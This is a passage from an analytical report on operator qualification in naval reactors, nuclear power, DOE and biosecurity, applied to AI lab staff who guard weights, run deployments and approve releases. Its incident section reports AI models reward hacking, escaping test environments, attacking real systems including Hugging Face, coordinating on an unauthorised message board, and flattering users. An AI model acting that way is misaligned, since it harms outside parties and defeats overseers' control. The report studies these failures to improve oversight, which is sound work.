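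The commission also found that much the same thing had happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators noticed the stuck valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned colleagues that operators might turn off the emergency pumps too early, but nobody passed his warning on to Three Mile Island. A one-page warning would probably have helped the operators there more than another year of physics. The failure to pass it on is strong evidence that central technical control mattered, because in the Navy a report like that would have gone to a headquarters that could change the instructions on every ship.

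The NRC raised the pass mark from 70% to 80%, with at least 70% in every section, and required an engineer to be available to advise each shift. Later it made the companies test operators on realistic simulators. It was slower to regulate training. Congress told it to in 1982, but it left the job to the industry until a court ruled in 1990 that this wasn't enough. Its 1993 rule still let companies comply by getting the industry's own accreditation.

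The companies had moved faster, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. They chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral and the first captain of USS Nautilus, as its first president. In 1985 INPO set up a national training academy, whose accrediting board reviews each plant's courses and can put them on probation. INPO also sends teams of experienced people from other companies to each plant for a week or two to watch operators work and grade the plant.

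Companies have reason to avoid a low grade, because INPO shows the results to the chief executives of all the companies together and the industry's mutual insurer takes them into account. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO in the early 1990s, traced much of this approach to the Navy.

INPO showed at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, that it could put pressure on a company's leaders, which an institute that only ran courses could not have done. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant's management for years. In early 1988 its president, Zack Pate, who had also served in nuclear submarines, sent a damning assessment to the company's directors, and the chief executive retired soon afterwards.

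The industry's results have improved greatly since 1980. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns that year, and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. The plants produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and around 90% in most years since 2000. The United States has not had a second meltdown.

Training is only one possible reason. The companies also altered control rooms and equipment, rewrote emergency procedures and got better at running ageing plants. Competition made shutdowns more expensive, and from 1999 larger firms bought many of the plants. INPO's programme covered every plant, so there were none without it for comparison. The nearest thing to a test was Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which had almost the same design as Unit 2, where the accident happened. In a 1983 report listed by Dickinson College, Rickover assessed the management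 of GPU Nuclear, the company that was to run Unit 1, and found the company competent. Unit 1 restarted in 1985 and ran safely until its owner closed it in 2019 for financial reasons. People and procedures probably explain much of the difference between the two reactors, although the company also modified Unit 1.

Operator training can't make up for bad decisions elsewhere in a company. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The control-room staff had licences and the plant had accredited training, but the people who most needed examining were the ones approving delays. Managers had put off cleaning and inspection, and the NRC had let the plant run for several weeks past the date it first wanted for a check.

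### The Department of Energy's attempt

The Energy Department already housed half of Naval Reactors, but it may not have been the easiest place to copy the office. Contractors did most of the Department's own nuclear work, including making and dismantling weapons, and federal staff oversaw them. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to check the safety of the sites where the contractors worked. The Secretary of Energy must answer the Board's recommendations publicly but may refuse them.

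Conway (1993), the Board's chairman, wrote in *Recommendation 93-3* that technical expertise in the Department was declining, and called the shortage of qualified people the most important safety problem at the sites. He quoted similar complaints from a decade of reviews, including the National Research Council's 1987 finding that the Department relied almost entirely on its contractors to spot safety problems at its weapons reactors. In 1991 the Secretary had told the President that many managers and employees lacked the technical knowledge to do their jobs.

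The Board asked the Department to make attracting and keeping excellent technical staff a main goal, and to seek permission to fill some key posts outside the normal civil service rules. It wanted one person in the Secretary's office to coordinate recruitment and qualification. It also suggested borrowing nuclear-qualified officers whom the armed forces no longer needed, and checking whether the people already in senior safety posts were qualified for them. This last step is the hardest for any organisation that introduces qualification late, because it may have to tell a senior manager that he can't keep his job.

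Krahn, who was on the Board's staff, made the fuller argument for copying the Navy. Naval Reactors practised what he called technical direction, in which its engineers knew as much as the best people at its contractors and so could reject a weak proposal and insist on a better one. The Department practised "management oversight", supervising contractors without necessarily understanding their work. Krahn thought that many people in the Department used its differences from the Navy as an excuse not to learn from it. He admitted that some naval practices might not transfer, but argued that both organisations were responsible for nuclear safety and had similar rules on paper. He wrote that to keep good people, the Department had to make its headquarters jobs attractive and prestigious.

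The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 93-3*, produced in November 1993, had separate tasks for recruitment, career planning, contractor training and the qualification of technical employees. The qualification task became the Technical Qualification Program. Federal staff who oversee nuclear safety have to meet a general standard on subjects such as radiation protection, a standard for their own specialty, and the requirements of their site. Qualified colleagues sign off on each item, and some jobs also require a written exam or an oral board. As designed, the process is quite similar to a naval qualification card.

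Progress was slow. Three years after the recommendation, John Crawford, who had screened candidates for Rickover, reviewed the results for the Board. *The DOE Technical Personnel Problem* (Crawford, 1996) still found a serious and persistent shortage of technically qualified people at headquarters and in the field. The Board asked for a new plan in 1997, and the Department submitted one the following May. In June 1999 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1999) praised the progress but complained that the last parts of the plan had been "languishing". In its final report that October, the Department credited much of the improvement to the Federal Technical Capability Panel, a group of senior staff (Department of Energy). The Board accepted the closure of the recommendation on 9 November 1999, more than six years after issuing it, according to the chronology in the Department of Energy's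 *Recommendation 93-3, Improving DOE Technical Capability in Defense Nuclear Facilities*.

Closing the recommendation showed that the Department had completed the agreed tasks, but not that its staff could now challenge a contractor. The Board returned to the problem in 2004 with a recommendation that warned against giving safety decisions to field offices before they had the people to make them. The Board wanted a central technical authority, which Naval Reactors had always had.

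The same doubts arose in 2014, when a drum of radioactive waste burst underground at the Department's disposal site in New Mexico and about 20 workers took in small amounts of radioactivity. A contractor at Los Alamos had packed the waste with an organic cat litter that reacted with it, and the Department's investigators criticised federal oversight as well as the contractors. The qualification programme was about 20 years old by then. One accident can't prove that the programme had failed, but it shows that completing qualification cards doesn't guarantee that someone will ask the right technical question.

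### The biologists who refused

The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. In 2008 the Justice Department said the culprit was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Some scientists still doubt the case against him. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, how to make sure that people who work with the most dangerous germs and toxins are reliable. US law calls these "select agents".

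Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes screen and monitor staff through personnel reliability programmes, which can include background investigations, medical and psychological tests, lie detectors, drug tests, credit checks and continued monitoring. Most of this is vetting, the part of the naval system that outsiders notice least. Rickover refused anyone who had committed a serious crime, and frequent traffic offences could count against a candidate. Headquarters reviewed sailors' disciplinary records throughout their careers and permanently removed anyone caught using drugs.

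NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) recommended against a national personnel reliability programme. Every five years, scientists already had to pass an FBI check of criminal records, immigration status and possible terrorist ties, and the FBI had begun comparing their names with its databases about every six months. The panel found little evidence that further screening would identify a person who meant harm. Psychological tests can often detect major mental illness, but are much worse at detecting malice. The panel thought credit checks would be almost meaningless, because the staff ranged from indebted students to tenured professors and nobody had an objective way to turn a debt into a measure of reliability.

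The panel also pointed out that, unlike plutonium, most select agents occur in nature and a thief can grow more from a tiny sample, so counting the stock doesn't reveal much. Model weights don't occur in nature, but a thief can copy them, so counting has the same limit.

The panel's strongest argument was about recruitment. Weapons laboratories had always been secret, and their staff expected strict security. But most research on select agents took place in the open, much of it at universities, and the best young scientists could easily choose another subject. The panel feared that a burdensome programme would drive research out of universities or abroad and leave the country worse prepared for an epidemic. It also thought that isolating these scientists from their colleagues might make an insider attack more likely. These predictions are reasonable, but the panel didn't estimate how many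 people would leave.

One of its findings was weaker. Fewer than 1% of applicants failed the FBI check, which the panel took as a sign that employers were already screening out unsuitable people, but the rate would also be low if the check missed most of the people it should catch. A parallel study, the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), noted that people accused or convicted in several major American spying and terrorism cases had already passed their screening, so it also looked at monitoring staff after hiring.

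The biosecurity panel preferred managers who knew their staff well, careful checks of previous employment, and training that taught people to report worrying behaviour without feeling like informers. It wanted laboratories to be free to set up stricter programmes, as long as they measured the costs and results. Imperiale reported in *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* a general lack of support among scientists for another alternative, a two-person rule under which nobody could work with these agents alone.

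The government later adopted the panel's suggestion to divide the long list of agents by risk, but in other respects it went further than the panel had advised. President Obama ordered the division in 2010, and rules issued in 2012 created a top tier for the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories that handle these agents must assess each person's suitability before giving access and keep watching for problems afterwards, but each laboratory designs its own procedure. Meanwhile, another group of experts had examined Ivins's medical records for the court and concluded that his psychiatric history should have kept him from getting access to anthrax. He had signed forms allowing the Army to see those records, but nobody followed up. So the problem in his case was more that nobody looked at the available information than that no test could have raised the alarm.

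The best-known failures since then have involved honest people. In 2014 the government's disease control centre in Atlanta moved anthrax that its staff wrongly believed was dead, and about 75 workers may have been exposed. The next year the military discovered that an Army site in Utah had spent about a decade shipping live anthrax labelled as dead. Vetting wouldn't have prevented either failure, because the people who sent the samples trusted a method of killing spores that didn't work reliably. A good examiner might have asked them how they knew the spores were dead.

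### What copying needed

The civilian nuclear industry is a counterexample to Rickover's claim that the system works only as a whole. Power companies improved a great deal even though they kept choosing their own staff, trained people mostly on simulators and never had a single director who interviewed everyone. But they did adopt some of the harder parts of the system, especially outside examiners, emergency practice and a way to pass the lessons of one plant's mistake on to all the others.

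Nuclear power companies also faced consequences if they fell behind. The NRC could shut a plant, insurers could charge more, and chief executives were embarrassed in front of their rivals. After 1979 they believed that another meltdown at any company could put them all out of business. At the Energy Department, the Board could only make recommendations, and the Department both ran the sites and judged whether its own people were good enough. It is much harder to reproduce a headquarters that will remove managers who fail than to copy a qualification card.

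The people at the top also had to understand the work. Wilkinson and Pate had run reactors, so a plant manager could not easily dismiss what they said. The Energy Department had too few qualified people to teach and examine the staff it was trying to qualify. Rickover had faced the same problem in the 1940s, when he and a few colleagues had to learn about reactors at Oak Ridge before he could hire and train hundreds more.

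Finally, a qualification programme needs jobs that stay the same long enough for someone to write an exam. Reactor operators at different plants do much the same work, and a good response to a stuck valve one year is usually still good the next. Research scientists change their experiments constantly, which is one reason checks on their character looked easier to standardise than checks on their skill. Their employers also compete for people who can work elsewhere without taking any test. The power companies had less to fear from this because INPO covered the whole industry, so an operator who disliked the exams would have faced them at every other plant.

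## What do AI labs ask of privileged staff now, and what has gone wrong?

AI labs promise to limit who can reach their model weights, to have more than one person approve the most sensitive actions, and to monitor their staff. Some also promise background checks and security training. None of the policies or guidance described below includes an exam that staff must pass before taking a privileged role, or a requirement to requalify later. Labs may test their staff privately, but none appears to have announced doing so.

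### What the labs promise

Most of these promises appear in safety frameworks, the documents in which a lab explains what it will do as its models become more dangerous. The labs write them voluntarily and change them often. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. The frameworks also leave out a lot, since a full account of a lab's security would help anyone planning to steal from it.

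The most common commitment is to limit access to model weights. OpenAI said in June 2024 that designated staff had to approve access to sensitive resources such as weights, and that the approval expired. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most capable models. Google DeepMind's framework matches each dangerous ability to a recommended level of security. Meta's February 2025 framework limits access to any model that could enable a catastrophe to a small number of experts. In August 2025 xAI said its security could stop motivated attackers without government backing from stealing its weights.

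These commitments protect less thoroughly against insiders than against outsiders. About a week before Anthropic announced its two-person rule, it narrowed the standard that includes the rule, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further on monitoring. The company plans to log all critical work on its models and have AI search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders", including the AI systems themselves. The policy also recommends that, once AI can do most AI research, every leading lab should be able to stop even its most privileged employees, including the chief executive, from misusing a model. The Navy's system had no such control over Rickover. Anthropic won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other labs don't, because it thinks a careful lab that slowed down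 would lose influence to careless ones.

The frameworks mostly specify who has the authority to approve a release. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic's version of October 2024 gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. Both companies named the people who decide, as Rickover would have wanted, but neither set out what those people had to know or how to check that they knew it.

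xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, but Elon Musk, who runs the company, seems to have had a different idea. In thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalled Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. Rickover had warned against exactly that.

Labs also decide when their own staff may use a new model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it let AI agents based on Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, work widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Reviewers therefore need to understand that a day of testing can miss serious problems.

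The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most specific rules about people. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Its safety and security chapter calls for background checks, where the law allows them, on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights. It also calls for training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and for a review of who has access at least every six months. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused.

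The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, draws mainly on that chapter and shows what a compliant policy might look like. The imaginary lab in the example would limit unmonitored access to weights, adopt safeguards against insiders, and meet at least the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. METR warned that the example was neither the state of the art nor its own recommendation.

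The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own industry body, gives similar advice in *Foundational Security Practices*, which draws on what member companies publish and on discussions with their security experts. It recommends giving each person the least access their job requires, dividing tasks so that nobody controls a whole system, and having two or more administrators cooperate on security-critical actions. It also recommends training staff about insider threats so that colleagues hold one another to account, and regularly testing incident response plans.

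Nearly all of this guidance includes the two-person rule, which protects a lab only if the second person examines the request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second approver would spot 90% of bad requests if he examined them properly, but he examines only 30% and approves the rest on trust. He would stop 27% of the bad requests. A qualification that raised his skill to 95% would increase that to 28.5%, while examining 60% of requests at his original skill would increase it to 54%. The instructors who shared answers at Charleston show how easily colleagues come to trust each other when they shouldn't.

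### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) defined the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 staff of leading AI companies. Each level describes the kind of attacker a lab could probably stop, starting with amateurs at Level 1. The table shows the other four levels and the main measures for staff that RAND adds at each. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

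| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Main staff measures added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular security training for everyone, including on configuration errors, and drills to identify and teach people who break the rules |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider threat programme and a way to report risks |
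| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | A stronger insider threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access to the data centre for everyone, and protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

RAND puts training at the bottom of the scale, as basic good practice. The drills at level 2 are meant to find people who ignore security rules, for example by sending staff a fake scam email to see who clicks on it. These drills are useful, but unlike casualty drills, they don't require anyone to diagnose a fault or decide what to shut down.

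The integrity tests at level 4 are the closest item on the list to an examination. A lab might arrange for a stranger to offer an engineer money for a file and see whether she reports the offer. This is a work sample for honesty, which neither an interview nor a written test can provide. It has the same weakness as Rickover's sawn-off chair, because staff who know that such tests exist may take a suspicious offer for one.

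The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought a lab could protect its weights only if it cut access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The measures that would do the most harm to productivity and working culture were the most controversial, so a naval-style qualification would probably have divided the same experts.

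RAND concluded that no lab could reach level 5 at the time. Some labs may also have fallen short of level 2, under which weights should be kept on servers and never on local devices. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of a group working on level 5 said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

RAND's second report on the subject, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. It found that these insights are harder to protect than weights because they exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. The experts it consulted judged that attackers of every kind could exploit weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures. Employees often give away secrets by accident, at a conference or over dinner,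 and a two-person rule on a storage system does not prevent that. The report called for vetting to government standards only at the highest levels, along with restrictions on researchers' travel and communications.

### A draft standard for level 5

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements that a lab could follow. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The acknowledgements include the head of security at OpenAI and a deputy head at Anthropic, though they may not agree with all of it.

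The draft divides a lab's jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate work to custody of the weights. The lab would check each person before granting access, using a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. For the top two levels, it would also interview the person and their references. It would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if someone changed jobs or monitoring raised a concern. By comparison, American scientists who work with dangerous germs now need a new FBI check at least every three years, down from five in 2009.

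The other obligations also increase with access. From the third level, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs. At the fourth, they would have to report travel, and at the fifth, they would face restrictions after leaving the company. Only people at the fifth level could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Two people would also have to authorise critical operations on the most capable models.

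These rules deal better with people who change after they are hired than Rickover's interviews did. The storage engineer from the earlier example, who began taking secret payments after the lab hired her, would face new checks within about a year. She would also already have had to declare outside work, though she could lie. Thiergart and colleagues left open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

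Almost all of this concerns trustworthiness. The draft draws on ten groups of security controls from a catalogue by NIST, the US standards agency, but leaves out the group on awareness and training. Someone could meet every personnel requirement in the draft without showing that they understood the system they were guarding.

The Task Force does not necessarily consider training unimportant, since its draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues also expect labs to adopt most of the controls in existing high-security standards, which include role-specific training. But experienced staff take years to prepare too. The Task Force wants labs to be able to implement level 5 within six months of deciding to, while a naval officer trains for about two and a half years before taking the engineer's examination. By the draft's reasoning, a programme to train and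 examine custodians is one of the measures to start early.

### Eight cases from 2025 and 2026

The table sorts eight cases by their main cause. They aren't a representative sample, because labs choose much of what they disclose. Three of the cases come from Anthropic, which publishes long accounts of its own mistakes. Mowshowitz wrote that he had expected Anthropic to have made mistakes at least this bad, but hadn't expected it to reveal all of them.

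| Main cause | Case | Could a qualification have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Anthropic reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks (2026) | Plausibly, for some of the errors |
| Missing knowledge | OpenAI released, then withdrew, a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users (April 2025) | Possibly |
| Faulty system design | Claude models reached real computer systems during misconfigured tests (April to July 2026) | Partly, if outside testers also had to qualify |
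| Faulty system design | OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test (July 2026) | Probably not, but it might have shortened the attack |
| Bad faith | Contractors used Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, without permission (2026) | No |
| Bad faith, probably | Someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions without approval (May 2025) | Probably not |
| Bad faith | A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets (convicted January 2026) | No |
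| None, because the decision held | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Nothing to prevent |

No case in the table has an unpractised response as its main cause, although slow responses made at least one of them worse. This is partly because a slow response rarely starts an incident, so a list of main causes will understate the value of drills.

#### Missing knowledge

The best case for a qualification is the routine work of checking warnings about training tasks. During part of its training, a model attempts many tasks and earns a score for each. If a task is badly designed, the model may learn to cheat to get the score. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag suspicious tasks, and staff decide whether each warning is correct.

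Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how this system came under strain in the spring of 2026, when the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. In April the company stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and restored them only after fixing them. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

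Anthropic also ran an experiment that suggests why such errors matter. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real sets of tasks in which a model could cheat or already had. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to get a better score. The same model before that training behaved far less badly, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment used a much higher proportion of flawed tasks than normal training would, so it doesn't show how much harm one reviewer's mistake does.

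A lab could easily test candidates for this job by giving them old warnings whose correct answers it already knows and counting their mistakes. Anthropic required every repaired task to be "re-certified" before it went back into training, but described no such requirement for the reviewers. We can't tell how many errors a test would have prevented, because some reviewers may have lacked knowledge and others may have been hurrying through a long queue, which a test wouldn't have shortened.

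On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. It explained that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and approved the release. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

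A good examining board could prepare an approver for this situation by showing him excellent test scores and one vague complaint from an experienced tester, then asking what he would want to know before signing. But OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery internally for some time, so the people who decided may have known about it and trusted the scores more. In that case, an exam would have helped only if it had taught them to rely less on the scores.

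Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. This may mean that OpenAI's approvers had learned from earlier mistakes. But the company had strong reasons to be careful after the Hugging Face attack two months earlier, and a sound decision under that much attention doesn't prove that the same people would resist pressure when they are under less scrutiny.

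#### Faulty system design

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested on their hacking ability, without the usual safeguards, in an environment that another organisation ran. Someone had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they may have taken the real systems for part of the exercise. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

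Anthropic's staff had relied largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment, and had not made sure that anyone verified it. They also did most of their monitoring afterwards, on a sample of the records. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident happened in April and that Anthropic didn't discover it for about three months. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic could not be sure of noticing the next incident.

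In early April Anthropic had begun a large effort to strengthen its security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that held weights or customer data, and set strict conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its normal work. But the effort overlooked model tests, especially those that outside organisations ran.

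Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is closed and that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for workarounds. Testers must also state the limits as instructions, and a monitor must watch the run and stop it if the model goes outside them. According to Anthropic, partners must meet these requirements before running unreleased models without the safeguards.

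A qualified Navy operator, used to having a second sailor check every list of valve positions, would have wanted a similar check before a dangerous test, and might have asked why nobody had tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment. This is a reasonable argument for qualifying the people who run such tests, though a programme that covered only Anthropic's employees might have missed the misconfiguration, which was in a partner's environment. A system that blocked each test until it had confirmed there was no internet connection would have been cheaper and more reliable than an exam.

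The incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations, was larger. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

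The isolation failed first, and an operator's examination wouldn't have strengthened it. But anyone reading the agents' messages would have had many chances to stop the attack over those three days. It is unclear from the public timeline whether OpenAI had an equivalent of the engineering officer of the watch, with the authority to stop the test at any moment. If it didn't, the company needed to create the post before it could qualify anyone for it. If it did, practice at recognising an escape and stopping a run might have shortened the attack.

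#### Bad faith

The contractors' case was partly a design failure too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including roughly two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. They took no weights or customer data. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

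That response was fast, so drills would have added little. Anthropic was slow to detect the misuse, and a written exam would not have revealed which contractors meant to break the rules. Vetting might have caught one or two, but people who intend misuse are rare among contractors, as among other insiders, which makes them hard to identify in advance. The safest improvement would be to give contractors access only to the models they need.

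The same report covers a more innocent mistake on the same platforms. Anthropic had left its biological filters off for about 50,000 contractors, and then had to correct an earlier safety report. Contractors did not cause this, and someone at Anthropic assigned to check the filters might have caught it. A qualification card could list this kind of routine check.

xAI's case involved a live deployment. On 14 May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorisation and had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, to publish them, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers at all hours. It didn't explain who had made the change or why, so the label of bad faith is a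 guess.

In a similar incident three months earlier, in February, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of the company's founders said that the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. If that account is right, the employee made an honest mistake and did not understand the limits of his job, and a short qualification for people who change live instructions could well have prevented it. The qualification probably wouldn't have stopped somebody who knew the rules and went round them in May, but a system that blocked changes without a second approval would have stopped both changes.

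The clearest case is a theft of trade secrets from Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train its AI models while secretly working with technology companies in China. He copied most of them in 2022 and 2023. The files did not include model weights, but an employee like him could have stolen those.

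Google had little chance of finding Ding by testing his knowledge, because his skill was what made him useful to both sides. The draft standard for level 5 is better aimed at people like him, because it would have required him to report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work. He could have hidden both, as he did from Google, but the lie would have given investigators one more thing to check.

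His colleagues might have been a better source. Prosecutors alleged that another employee used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at work in California while he was in China. It's not clear how much that person knew about the thefts. Training staff to report such things isn't enough, as the silence about the cheating at Charleston showed. A lab also has to persuade them that a favour for a friend is worth reporting.

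## What would a qualification for weights, deployments and release approvals contain?

No AI lab appears to have published a qualification for any of the three jobs, so the design below borrows from the Navy and from companies that train engineers to respond when an online service fails. Anything in it without a named source, including the numbers, is an untested proposal.

### What Google and NIST already have

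Large internet services keep an engineer on call at all hours. She carries the alarm and has to start dealing with a fault within minutes. Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes how the company prepares people for this. (SREs, or site reliability engineers, keep its services running.)

The team that runs Google Search gives each newcomer a learning checklist with a section for each part of the system. Each section lists the engineers who know that part best, the documents to read, and what the newcomer must know before moving on, such as how to undo a release. It also includes questions that require some reasoning, such as how to repair a faulty update to the location data, and a mentor checks the answers. Newcomers can only view the live system at first, and earn permission to change it as they complete sections.

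Next, the alarm system copies alerts to the newcomer, at first only during working hours. A qualified engineer still deals with each fault and explains his reasoning to her afterwards. Google recommends that she shadow several colleagues, because all of them have to be comfortable leaving her in charge of the service. Some teams then swap the roles, so the newcomer responds to the alerts while the experienced engineer diagnoses each fault separately, changes nothing, and helps if she needs it. Some teams finish with an exam, and others accept the completed checklist.

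This is close to the Navy's sequence of card, supervised watches and board, and Google adopted it without a regulator. Like the Navy, the company warns against training people only on procedures, since they will have to improvise when a procedure fails. It called its methods effective but published no comparison with engineers trained another way.

The nearest thing to a published competence standard for AI security staff is part of the NICE Framework, a catalogue of cybersecurity jobs and skills maintained by the standards agency NIST. *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements on AI security. They cover understanding AI systems and using them securely, and NIST described the set as "broad, basic". The catalogue's established jobs in incident response and insider threat analysis are more useful to a lab. *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, a reference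 sheet on the newer edition, lists 106 statements for incident response and 168 for insider threat analysis. The catalogue lists what people should know and do, but doesn't include an exam or a pass mark.

In December 2025, NIST also released for comment a draft guide to applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). According to Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles*, the draft recommends training staff on what AI systems can do, where they fail and how the threats to them are changing. That training would be reasonable for a lab's whole workforce, but it is much too general for the few people in privileged roles.

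### The deployment operator

The person who runs a live deployment has the job most like a watchstander's, so this qualification can borrow the most from the Navy. The card below is for a fictional lab's public chat service. "On-call practice" means that Google or other software companies already do something similar. Some of the Navy's items needed adapting, and the time limits and counts are all guesses that a lab would have to adjust.

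| Part of the card | What the candidate must do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Draw the path of a request from the user to the model and back, marking every filter and every setting that can change the answer | On-call practice |
| Current state | Find out which model version, standing instructions and filters are live, by two separate methods | On-call practice |
| Limits | List the changes that need a second person, and name who can approve them at night | New |
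| Rollout | Send a new version to 1% of users, compare it with the old one, and decide whether to go further (three times) | On-call practice |
| Rollback | Undo a model version, a filter change and a change of instructions, each within 10 minutes, and prove that each one worked | On-call practice |
| Withdrawal | Take the model away from every user on a full copy of the service, then restore it | New |
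| Shifts | Shadow six shifts with at least three different operators, then run four while a qualified operator watches | On-call practice, Navy |
| Drills | Handle three unannounced faults: a filter that stops working without an alarm, a rollback that fails, and a model that acts outside its permissions | Navy |
| Examination | Pass a written exam with unseen questions, then a board of three that includes someone from another team | Navy |
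| Authority | Run a shift alone, restore earlier settings, tighten filters, and withdraw the model without asking anyone | New |
| Expiry | After 12 months, 60 days without a shift, a move to another service or a major change to this one; immediately for bypassing a check or signing falsely | Navy |

A qualified operator signs for each item up to and including the drills, after watching the candidate do it or questioning her about it. The head of deployment signs last, once the board has recommended the candidate.

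The authority row lets one person do anything that makes the service more restricted but requires two people to loosen anything. Withdrawing a model by mistake costs the lab some money and annoys its users for half an hour, while waiting for permission during a real emergency may let thousands of harmful answers through. Operators need to know about one exception. Going back to an older version is not always the safe choice, because it may have a security hole that the newer one fixed.

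A dishonest operator could abuse this power by taking the service down, but the lab would notice quickly and could restore it. That risk is much easier to accept than letting one person release an unfiltered model.

The board might ask a candidate what she would do in the following case. It is 2.40 a.m. An hour ago the team released a new version of the model to a random 10% of users, who have since made 200,000 requests. Speed and error counts are normal. The safety filter is blocking about 40 requests in every 10,000 from users on the old version, as usual, but only 15 in every 10,000 from users on the new one.

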